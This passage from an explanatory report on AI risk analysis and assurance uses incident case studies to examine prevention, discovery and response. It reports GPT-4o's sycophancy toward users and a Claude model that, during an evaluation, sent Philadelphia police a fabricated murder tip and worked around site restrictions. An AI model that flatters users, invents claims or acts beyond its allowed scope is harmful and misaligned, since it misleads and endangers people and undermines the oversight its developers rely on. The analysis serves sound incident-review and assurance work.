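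The delays are simple subtractions:

- Discovery delay = time noticed − time the outcome arose
- Response delay = time corrected − time noticed

A factor belongs to prevention if it made the outcome more likely, to discovery if it lengthened the first delay, and to response if it lengthened the second. The date a weakness began doesn't determine its stage.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

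OpenAI explained the incident twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it said it had caused the problem by giving too much weight to short-term feedback, but it gave no timeline and said almost nothing about how anyone had noticed it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, has most of what an analyst needs. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had called the first explanation "relatively thin", but he compared the second to a good postmortem of a computer outage.

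A suitable outcome would be: "ChatGPT flatters users or encourages their harmful impulses more than the previous version did." The table shows the timeline.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | A small number of users try the new version and like it; some expert testers say that it feels slightly off |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
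| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI recognises the problem and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | The restoration finishes after about 24 hours |

Discovery took about three days from the start of the release. OpenAI had a partial correction in place the same night and a full one two days later. Trial users had received the new version earlier, but OpenAI doesn't give the trial dates.

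Testing sounds like discovery, but here most of it belongs to prevention, because a failed test could have stopped the release before nearly all users saw the new version. Most of the weaknesses that OpenAI describes are in this stage:

- The developers added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of training, the model becomes more likely to give the sorts of answers that earn high rewards. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.
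- Each change had looked beneficial separately. The trouble may have come from combining them.
- None of the tests for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.
- The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. A person whom ChatGPT encourages to make a rash decision needn't have any bad intentions.
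- OpenAI had no firm rule for what to do when testers were uneasy but the numbers looked good. It released the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI judged it by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. But it had also used the ratings in training, and using the same ratings to train and test a model is a common cause of failure. If people tend to reward flattery, their ratings push the model towards flattery in training and then make the trial look successful.

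The expert testers didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Their unease was vague, but it didn't depend on whether ordinary users enjoyed the answers, so it deserved more weight than another favourable rating would have.

After the release, OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage, internal signals and users' feedback. It doesn't explain which of these revealed the fault, but it thanked "everyone who's spoken up" in its first account, so complaints probably helped. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. The lack of an announcement is a factor in the discovery stage, because users might have complained sooner if they had known about the update.

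The response stage worked best. OpenAI had a quick remedy that reduced much of the harm and a slower one that removed the update. It also had a previous version without the fault, whereas Company A's stored models all share the same bias.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions help for people who had already acted on the answers. The company counted 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. If the update had led even one in a million of them to make a bad decision, about 500 people would have been affected, and restoring the old version would not have undone their decisions.

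OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These are nearly all prevention measures, which is reasonable since most of the failures came before the release. OpenAI's promise to announce even small updates should also help discovery, because users who know that something has changed can look for its effects.

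### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The response to the flattering update took days. In a case the following year, nobody noticed the problem for more than two months.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The model wrote that it might have information and had seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. It had not seen anyone, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's observation that the website didn't describe the killer.

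Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company groups the incidents it found into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. For the look-back, the outcome could be "Claude sends false information to an outside organisation".

According to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip at 11:27 pm on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The discovery delay was 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, though the full gap was 81 days, which is closer to three months.

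The clearest prevention factor is the instructions. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but the model would have had to read the rule that way. A list of forbidden actions permits anything its writers forget, so Anthropic could have listed the permitted actions instead. It could also have used copies of webpages whose forms didn't send anything.

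Discovery probably failed because nobody examined the records in time, not because there were none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records after Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic must also have had some trace of the event, since it discovered the tip 72 days later. Both organisations could therefore have discovered it earlier. In the RCModel's terms, traceability was adequate and the weakness was closer to auditability.

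The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. ABC News reports that officials did not explain why. The spam filter limited the tip's effect without anyone at Anthropic or the police noticing that an AI had sent a false tip, so it doesn't fit easily into a model in which response follows discovery. The filter also belonged to the police, who neither provided nor used Claude.

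The analyst could instead choose the outcome "A false tip reaches homicide detectives." The filter would then be a prevention control that worked, and the incident would be a near miss. Either choice is defensible, but the analyst shouldn't count the filter as one of Anthropic's safeguards. One blocked tip also doesn't show that the filter would stop the next one. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal. That fairly describes what happened in Philadelphia, but it doesn't measure how well Anthropic's controls worked.

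Anthropic notified the government agencies involved in its cases, briefed the White House and said it was changing its training. Fortune reported that Anthropic called most of the behaviours "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip looks different because the instructions didn't forbid using the form. Training a model to respect restrictions may not help much where nobody has written one.

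*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny, the access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these." This makes sense in terms of the three stages, because discovery had failed and Anthropic added a strong prevention control that works without it. The drawback is that tests without the live web may reveal less about how a model behaves there.

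### The test car in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

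| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software keeps changing its classification and does not predict that she will enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | The software places her partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software recognises the danger but starts a one-second pause before acting |
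| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. If we define the outcome as the car being on course to hit a person, the software took at least 4.4 seconds to discover it, measured from the first detection to when it recognised the danger.

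A short calculation shows what this delay cost. Just before the crash the car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, and the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared:

Stopping distance = 19.7² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres

The car covered 28 metres in about 1.4 seconds, so the brakes had to come on at least 1.4 seconds before impact to stop it in time. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, slightly too late. But if the car had braked fully at that moment, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 18 mph instead of 39. Real brakes take a moment to act, so these figures are a little optimistic.

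A discovery delay of 72 days did little damage in Philadelphia, while one of 4.4 seconds was fatal in Tempe. The analyst should therefore compare each delay with the time in which people or software could still have corrected the outcome. In Tempe, that time ran out about 1.4 seconds before the impact, and discovery after that could only have reduced the harm.

A company that tests cars on public roads can't stop people from crossing those roads, so prevention could never have been enough. The service also depended on discovery and response, and both had several weaknesses.

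For discovery, the designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't use them to detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. The operator, who might have seen her, was looking down at a phone for most of those seconds.

At the response stage, Uber had added the one-second pause so that false alarms wouldn't cause hard braking. The software also wouldn't brake hard if that could only soften a crash, not avoid it. In both situations, Uber relied on the operator. The car had emergency braking from Volvo, its manufacturer, but Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was in control. In Volvo's simulations, this braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 runs.

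The operator was therefore the main backup for both discovery and response, and both failed when the operator was distracted. About five months before the accident, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Its supervisors had video recordings of operators at work but rarely checked them. The stages of the accident lasted seconds, but the timeline has to begin months earlier to include these decisions.

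After the 2018 crash, Uber removed the pause, let the software brake hard even when braking couldn't fully prevent a crash, kept Volvo's braking active and put a second person back in the car. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries passengers around Tempe with nobody at the wheel. US regulators began requiring companies to report crashes of automated cars in 2021.

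Driverless cars avoid the driver distraction that mattered in Tempe, but they also leave the first response to software. In San Francisco in October 2023, another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. This automatic response made the harm worse because the software had misclassified the collision. A look-back should therefore check whether the response was right, as well as how quickly it came.

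### What organisations report doing after an incident

Three cases can't show how organisations usually respond. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from the AIAAIC Repository and 7,027 from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor.

For each entry, they took one news article and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to identify any actions people took after the incident. The model found no response in 2,803 articles, some of which may not have described an AI incident at all. A formatting problem removed nine more entries. GPT-5-mini then sorted the responses in the remaining 6,893 entries, giving each entry up to five labels.

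Popchanovska and colleagues began with MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, which groups 831 measures from 13 frameworks into four categories: governance and oversight, technical and security controls, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. They added four more categories because many actions in the news reports didn't fit the existing ones well. The percentages in the table are ranges across the three collections.

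| Added category | Example | Share of entries with such a response |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | A company disables a chatbot feature | 19.5% to 25.2% |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | A court fines lawyers who cited invented cases | 33.5% to 44.6% |
| Financial, economic and market controls | A company compensates its customers | 12.6% to 15.8% |
| Avoidance and denial | A company publicly rejects responsibility | 3.3% to 4.4% |

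They also added two subcategories to the original four categories, one for investigating a specific incident and one for training and support. All the additions together accounted for 36.9% of the labels in the AI Incident Database, 37.1% in the AIAAIC Repository and 41.9% in the OECD collection. Between 76.9% and 80.5% of entries had at least one of the added labels.

The figures make the older list look more incomplete than it was. Investigating an incident is the most common response in the study, and the MIT list already covered part of it under testing and incident response. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that the new category for restrictions also overlaps with emergency shutdowns, which were on the MIT list. The clearest additions are denial, which isn't a way of reducing risk, and the actions of courts, regulators and markets.

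These outside actors matter for risk chains because the RCModel's map leaves them out. In each collection, at least a third of the entries involve legal or regulatory action. An analyst who looks for responses only on the map would miss people who may be able to force a correction when the provider won't make one.

In one of the study's cases, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. Air Canada didn't refund him but said it would update the chatbot, which might protect future customers. The harm to him was repaired only when a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

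The percentages are approximate. Popchanovska and colleagues didn't remove incidents that appeared in more than one collection, and they gave GPT-5-mini the names of the subcategories without the definitions. When two people labelled 300 entries under the same conditions, only 66% of the labels that either person chose were chosen by both. The model's labels overlapped more with each person's, at 76% and 81%.

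The study records what news articles reported, including promises that organisations may not have kept. It doesn't measure whether any response reduced harm. A common response isn't necessarily a good one, so an analyst can use the categories for ideas but not as evidence that a particular control works.

### Three mistakes in looking back

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group tended to rate the ending it had heard as more likely than other groups did, even when he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending.

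The testers' unease about GPT-4o looks like an obvious warning now, but an outsider can't tell how strong it was at the time, because OpenAI doesn't say in its accounts how often testers felt uneasy about harmless updates. A company can use such a warning only if it doesn't also appear before most harmless updates. If testers felt uneasy about half of them, for example, a rule that blocked a release whenever testers were uneasy would stop half the good ones.

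The analyst can reduce hindsight bias by looking for cases in which the same signal appeared and nothing went wrong. The analyst can also give the evidence from before the incident to someone who doesn't know how it ended, and ask what they would have done. Knowing that someone died makes the one-second pause in Uber's software look reckless, but a test car that brakes hard at every false alarm is also dangerous. It is fair to criticise Uber for relying on a single operator to cover the pause without making sure that the operator was watching.

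Analysts also tend to stop at the person nearest the harm. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, but it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. If the analysis ended there, the obvious fix would be to hire a more careful operator. But that person would still spend hours alone watching a car that seldom needed help, which people are notoriously bad at doing.

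It helps to ask whether another sensible person in the same position might have done the same thing. If so, the analyst should look for the earlier decisions that put the person in that position, such as the move to one operator. The same applies when the actor closest to the failure is a model. Blaming Claude for the false tip leads to more training but could leave the gap in the instructions unfixed. Some accident researchers go further and reject the search for a chain of failures.

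The third mistake is to assume that nothing happened because public reports don't mention it. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that news articles cover lawsuits, fines and public statements more readily than internal repairs. They also expect avoidance to be underreported, since a company that stays silent about a problem rarely gives journalists anything to write about.

This problem affects the discovery stage most. An incident enters a public collection only after somebody discovers it, so harms that nobody notices are missing. Popchanovska and colleagues used a single article for each entry and left out measures from before the incident, so their data can't show how long problems went unnoticed. They leave the link between responses and the duration of harm to future research.

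Even good reports of the same incident can differ in whether they give the date of discovery. Fortune gives the dates when the false tip was made and when the police learned of it, but not the date when Anthropic found it. A reader who saw only that article would know the gap was 81 days, but couldn't divide it into 72 days for discovery and nine for response. The analyst should mark the missing date as unknown and ask the company for it, as well as who noticed the problem and what made them look.

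## Using risk chains in AI assurance

The analyst who draws a risk chain often works for the company that wants to launch the service, so someone else should check the result. This check is a form of AI assurance, which means gathering and checking evidence that claims about an AI service are justified. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says the evidence should make a claim rational to believe, and later experience should very probably confirm it. That standard is meant for systems that must rarely fail, perhaps no more than once in a million uses. A hiring service can tolerate more errors, but its reviewer still needs to know what the company is claiming and why anyone should believe it.

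Demand for such reviewers is growing. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

### Completeness, design and operation

A reviewer has to ask whether the chain is complete, whether each control is well designed, and whether each control works in practice. It helps to keep these questions separate, because staff can correctly carry out a poorly designed control. For example, Company A might compare pass rates by sex every month as planned, but only for the group as a whole, which can hide a bias in one subsidiary.

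Auditors of financial controls under J-SOX already assess the design of controls separately from their operation. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, a voluntary code, make the same distinction for AI. Their appendix, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）* (総務省 [Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications], 2026), advises companies to have both the design and the operation of their AI management checked by an expert who had no part in either.

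The appendix also contains a design fault, apparently by accident. One of its fictional companies worries that it won't be able to check past decisions without old versions of its model. Its control is to keep the training data. Retraining on the same data may not reproduce the old model exactly, so staff could follow this control perfectly and still be unable to investigate a decision.

Completeness is the hardest of the three to judge, because testing the existing controls can't reveal a missing one. The reviewer should list possible risk factors before reading the company's chain, since it is hard to think of other possibilities after seeing a finished drawing. The two lists also allow a rough estimate of what both sides missed, using a formula that biologists use to count animals:

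Estimated total = (factors on first list × factors on second list) ÷ factors on both lists

If the company lists 12 factors, the reviewer lists 10 and 8 appear on both, the estimated total is 15. Together the lists contain 14 different factors, so about one is missing. The estimate will be too low if the company and the reviewer think alike, because they will tend to overlook the same factors.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers often draw the boundary of a system too narrowly, including the people who deal with it directly but overlooking its wider social setting. A reviewer should therefore ask who would suffer the harm and whether the chain includes a way for them to report it.

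### Turning controls into claims and tests

Most controls in the published chains are instructions, such as to remove sex from the model's inputs, but the reviewer needs a claim about what each instruction achieves. The table gives such a claim for one control from each stage of Company A's fairness scenario.

| Control | Claim | Evidence needed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention: remove sex and nationality from the inputs | Changing the details that reveal an applicant's sex doesn't change the verdict | List of inputs, code and release records for the live model | Change only those details in real applications and compare the verdicts |
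| Discovery: compare pass rates by sex every month | If women's pass rate for any type of job falls below 80% of men's, the head of personnel knows within a week of the month's end | Past reports, the counts behind them and the dates they arrived | Put an artificial gap into a copy of one month's records and see whether a warning arrives |
| Response: name the people who may overrule the model | Within one working day of a warning, a named person can suspend the model and have recruiters reread its rejections | Written authority, names of deputies, records of past suspensions | Hold an unannounced drill and follow several rejected applications until someone has reread them |

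The prevention claim is deliberately stronger than the control. A reviewer who checked only that the field for sex had been removed would learn only that the developers had followed the instruction. Changing "women's rugby club" to "rugby club" shows whether the model still reacts to a stand-in for sex. This test wouldn't reveal every kind of unfairness. For example, the model might favour experience that few women have had the chance to gain.

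For the discovery test, the reviewer should put the artificial gap into one type of job at one subsidiary, to check that the comparison doesn't pool everyone. The test is particularly useful if the monthly reports have never produced a warning, because Company A would get the same clean reports whether the model was fair or the comparison didn't work.

The response drill should begin as a real case might, with a recruiter who suspects a problem, preferably on a day when the head of personnel is away. One of the fictional companies in the appendix by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) rehearses its incident plan at least once a year because it regards a plan that nobody can carry out as a serious risk. Similarly, Japan's AI Safety Institute writes in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) that a company has an incident response "posture" only if the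 necessary functions are actually operating, and that an organisation chart alone is not enough.

### What 59 successful trials show

Suppose the reviewer tries the prevention test on 59 randomly chosen applications and the verdict never changes. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of this result would be:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485, or just under 5%

The reviewer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. With 58 trials, the chance of seeing no failures at a 5% failure rate would be 5.1%, slightly above the 5% limit. A test that allows one failure needs 93 trials to support the same conclusion, and the reviewer has to choose between the two plans before starting.

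A test of 59 trials rejects most bad controls, but also many fairly good ones. A control that fails 2% of the time has about a 70% chance of failing at least once in the test.

Stronger claims require many more trials. It takes 299 successful trials to support a failure rate below 1%, and about three million to support a rate below one in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby think testing alone is not enough for anything beyond everyday risks. For a dangerous system, they want engineers to understand how it works, not just observe that it has worked so far.

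The calculation assumes that the trials are random and independent, that the control stays the same, and that the reviewer can recognise a failure. Company A could easily break these assumptions:

- **Selection:** The personnel department chooses the applications and leaves out the awkward ones.
- **Shared causes:** The reviewer tests whether recruiters check the model's rejections, but all 59 cases come from one careful recruiter. The result says little about the others.
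- **Change:** The company retrains its model daily, so a test on Monday applies to Monday's model.
- **Repetition:** The company repeats the test until it passes and reports only the last attempt. A control with a 5% failure rate has about a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Some controls don't operate often enough for this method. The monthly comparison produces only twelve results a year, and twelve successes support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 22%. The reviewer will learn more about such a control by examining its design and planting artificial gaps.

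A lack of reported incidents is also different from a series of successful trials. In the same appendix, the IT company NTT DATA reports that it kept incidents down across about 200 AI projects between April 2023 and the end of 2024. Even if there had been no known incidents, it would be wrong to put 200 into the formula, because the projects weren't random trials of one control and an unnoticed incident would count as a success.

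### From a risk chain to an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim. For Company A, the main claim might be: "For no type of job does the service pass women at less than 80% of the rate for similarly qualified men for longer than three months." The chain helps to divide this into smaller claims:

1. Such gaps seldom arise. The evidence includes tests with altered applications.
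2. If a gap arises, the head of personnel learns of it from the monthly comparison. The evidence includes old reports and the test with an artificial gap.
3. After a warning, the company suspends the model within one working day. The evidence comes from drills.

The argument must also include the reason these claims are enough. A gap that begins late in one month may not appear in that month's report, but it should appear in the next. This leaves time to act before the three months are over, provided that the comparison can detect a gap among similarly qualified applicants and that no common cause makes both the comparison and the response fail.

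The published risk chains contain scenarios and controls, but no limit on the harm, no evidence attached to each control and no argument that the controls are sufficient together. A reviewer also can't turn a risk chain into an assurance case just by relabelling the boxes, because the lines in a risk chain join factors in order of effect, while those in an assurance case join each statement to whatever supports it.

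An assurance case must also answer reasons for doubt, which engineers call defeaters. For example, Company A knows little about the qualifications of the people it rejects, so it may not be able to tell which men and women are "similarly qualified". Each chain covers only one scenario, so a case for the whole service would also need an argument that the list of scenarios is adequate.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can currently provide strong assurance for the AI model itself, because developers produce its behaviour by experiment and don't understand its inner workings in enough detail. They recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that check what it does. They call this the "dependability" perspective and contrast it with "trustworthiness", which relies more on careful training and testing of the model. They accept that many services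 need some of both.

A reviewer who followed their advice would give little weight to Company A's balanced training data and more to the checks outside the model. But their approach is easier to apply to an oil plant than to hiring, because a simple device can act on a single dangerous temperature reading, while a bias may be visible only across hundreds of verdicts. Company A could partly solve this by holding back its rejection letters until it has compared the results for a whole batch of applicants.

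In Bloomfield and Rushby's vocabulary, an error is a wrong state inside a system, and a failure occurs when the system departs from the behaviour people expect of it. If we treat Company A's whole hiring service as the system, a wrong verdict is an error and a wrongful rejection letter is a failure. A recruiter who overrules the verdict before the letter goes out prevents the failure, which they call fault tolerance. Reopening the application after the letter has gone out is closer to what they call resilience. The RCModel puts both under response, but the reviewer should test them separately because only the first spares the applicant the rejection.

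### How far organisations use the method

There is little public evidence that companies use risk chains for assurance, though they may do so privately. The University of Tokyo has a study group with Deloitte Tohmatsu, but its published cases are all fictional. The known practical uses are small, such as the trials at NEC and in Kashiwa-no-ha. There seems to be no published account of an outside reviewer using a risk chain to approve or reject a real service.

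Version 1.2 of Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, dated 31 March 2026, cites the RCModel, but only as a source of examples. Its appendix has a table of typical AI services that begins with Company A's hiring service, and a footnote credits the university's published cases. A shorter summary from the communications and economy ministries, 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）概要* (2026), repeats the example without the credit.

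The ministries made one improvement to the example by adding job applicants, whom the RCModel's map leaves out. Their table lists applicants in a column for people outside the business who may benefit from an AI service or suffer a loss.

The appendix's general advice also uses "risk chain" (リスクチェーン), usually beside "value chain", for risks that run through several organisations. This isn't a recommendation to draw an RCModel chain. The materials 総務省 suggests for assessing AI systems include the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and the OECD's system for classifying AI, but not the RCModel. Eleven organisations, including NEC, describe their AI governance in the appendix, and none of them mentions the model.

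The AI Safety Institute's incident guidance shares some ideas with the RCModel, though it doesn't cite the model either. The Institute argues that companies can't prevent every AI incident and must also be able to observe what a system is doing and control it, which roughly match discovery and response. A company that can observe its AI but not control it will recognise a fault without being able to intervene. If it has control but can't observe the system, it may have to shut down everything because it can't find the part that failed.

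No certification scheme seems to require the RCModel. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, lets an organisation choose its own method of assessing risk. A company could therefore use risk chains in its work towards a certificate, but the certificate wouldn't be an endorsement of the method.

### What current rules require at each stage

The EU's AI Act treats software that filters job applications as high-risk. The table compares the Act's main duties for providers of high-risk systems with ISO/IEC 42001 and the Japanese guidelines.

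| Stage | EU AI Act | ISO/IEC 42001 | Japan's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Article 9: identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the system against limits set in advance | Assess risks and effects on people, then choose controls | Compare the service with the company's AI policy, with help from people outside the project |
| Discovery | Article 72: collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Monitor performance and carry out internal audits | Monitor both trial and full operation and record the results |
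| Response | Article 73: report serious incidents to the authorities, investigate them and take corrective action | Correct failures to meet requirements and deal with their causes | Plan and rehearse the response, including help for people who suffer harm |

The EU duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for hiring systems and other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

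Article 73 normally gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident, so discrimination in hiring might qualify. But the 15 days begin only when someone becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it, which would have met a 15-day limit even though finding the tip took much longer. The reporting deadline therefore doesn't address slow discovery, so the monitoring duty in Article 72 is especially important.

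None of the three EU articles in the table expressly requires Company A to reopen the applications of people it wrongly rejected. The Japanese guidelines are clearer about repairing harm, but they are voluntary. A reviewer who checked only for legal compliance could miss this gap in the response stage.

ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary, and outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets it. Amazon Web Services obtained a certificate in November 2024 and NTT DATA in November 2025. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI. It can show that Company A has a process for finding and correcting faults, but the reviewer still has to test whether the hiring service treats women fairly.

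### Signs of a chain drawn for show

A reviewer can start by checking the dates on the risk chain. If Company A finished the chain after deciding to launch the service, and changed nothing because of it, the company probably drew the chain to justify the decision. A chain that has stayed the same while the model, data and staff have changed is also suspicious.

The wording of the controls can also be evidence of bad faith. For example, "Keep the model's tendencies in mind" describes nothing a reviewer could observe. A control assigned to a large department has the same problem if nobody there can say who does the work. Copied text is weaker evidence, since even the university's published cases contain a duplicated scenario.

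Some companies offer only documents as evidence. In a fictional example from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, a developer explains to its customers when not to use its AI and asks them to sign a statement that they heard the explanation. This is sensible, but the signature shows only that the conversation took place. The reviewer still needs to find out whether the customers avoid those uses.

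A review can also be superficial. The ministry warns that auditors who know little about AI may criticise visible daily procedures but say little about design and development. At Company A, such an auditor might notice that a monthly report was two days late but not ask whether it compared the right groups.

According to the appendix, checklists also tend to become a formality as they grow. One fictional company keeps its list short by removing items that have become routine. This may save time, but it is risky for controls that people perform from habit, because people may not notice when the habit lapses. Another fictional company instead attaches a checklist to each progress report, because its staff are so expert that they assume their colleagues have already done what is necessary.

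A reviewer should be wary if every control has passed every test and the company reports no remaining risk. Controls in regular use tend to produce false alarms, missing records and disagreements about who should act, so it is worth asking each control's owner when it last went wrong and what happened next. A named owner who has never heard of the control is a more serious problem than any shown in the risk chain diagram.

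## Comparison with failure-mode tables, fault trees and bow-tie diagrams

Engineers were analysing failures with tables and diagrams decades before the RCModel appeared. A company that already uses one of these methods can check whether it also needs risk chains by analysing the same harm with each method. Here the harm is that Company A's model underrates qualified women and the company rejects them. As before, the ratings and counts are invented.

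### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) produces a table of the ways each part of a product or process could fail. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) traces the idea to 1949 and its first description to a US military standard. Ford brought FMEA to the car industry in the 1970s, and the industry now requires it.

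The team goes through the parts or steps in turn. For each failure mode, meaning one thing that could go wrong at that step, it writes down the cause, the effect and the measures already in place. It then rates three things from 1 to 10:

- Severity: how bad the effect would be.
- Occurrence: how often the cause is likely to arise.
- Detection: how hard it would be to detect the cause or the failure. A high number means poor detection.

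Multiplying the ratings gives a score between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the highest scores first:

Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A short table for Company A might look like this.

| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter loads an application | Part of the text is missing | Unusual file format | 6 | 3 | 5 | 90 |
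| Model gives its verdict | It fails qualified women too often | Past recruiters' unfair decisions | 8 | 4 | 7 | 224 |
| Recruiter decides | The recruiter accepts a wrong "fail" | No time to read the application | 8 | 6 | 6 | 288 |
| Company retrains the model | The bias grows | Recruiters' decisions copy the model's verdicts | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |

The team rated the biased verdict 8 for severity because losing a job opportunity is serious, 4 for occurrence because it thinks the cause is fairly uncommon, and 7 for detection because nobody compares the results for men and women. The score is 8 × 4 × 7 = 224. Scales from the car industry keep the top severity rating for danger to people, which would make almost every unfair decision look minor, so Company A would need its own scale.

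The fairness chain does not include the missing-text failure, because an analyst who starts from one harm has no reason to look at file formats. FMEA is good at finding such failures. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes FMEA as aimed at comprehensive coverage rather than long causal chains.

The drawback is that the table splits the fairness scenario into three rows. The biased verdict, the recruiter's acceptance of it and the retraining form one sequence, but each has its own score and the table doesn't connect them. Barsalou also lists as a weakness that FMEA doesn't cover failures that arise when several events happen together.

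### Why multiplying the ratings misleads

The ratings are only rankings. An effect rated 8 is worse than one rated 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the ratings treats it as twice as bad, and lets a good rating in one column offset a terrible one in another.

Multiplying ratings for severity, occurrence and detection can give very different failures the same score. Barsalou compares a failure rated 10, 6 and 2 respectively with one rated 2, 6 and 10, both of which score 120. The first could kill someone, although the company would probably detect it, while customers would hardly notice the second. Gray (2019) makes the same point in slides introducing the *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, noting that 21 different combinations of ratings can produce a score of 80.

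The score also has a factor for discovery but none for response, which is a problem for a service like Company A's. Suppose the company starts comparing pass rates every month, and the team lowers the detection rating for the biased verdict from 7 to 3. The score falls from 224 to 96, but if nobody has the authority to suspend the model, the company still rejects just as many qualified women. The team could lower the severity rating once it has a procedure for reopening applications, but that would be right only for the cases somebody discovers.

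### The 2019 replacement for the score

The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American industry body, and the VDA, the German carmakers' association, used to publish separate FMEA manuals. Suppliers to carmakers in both regions had to follow two sets of rating tables. In June 2019 the two bodies published a joint handbook, which AIAG (2019) called the first international guide to FMEA. The handbook replaced the score with an "action priority" of high, medium or low.

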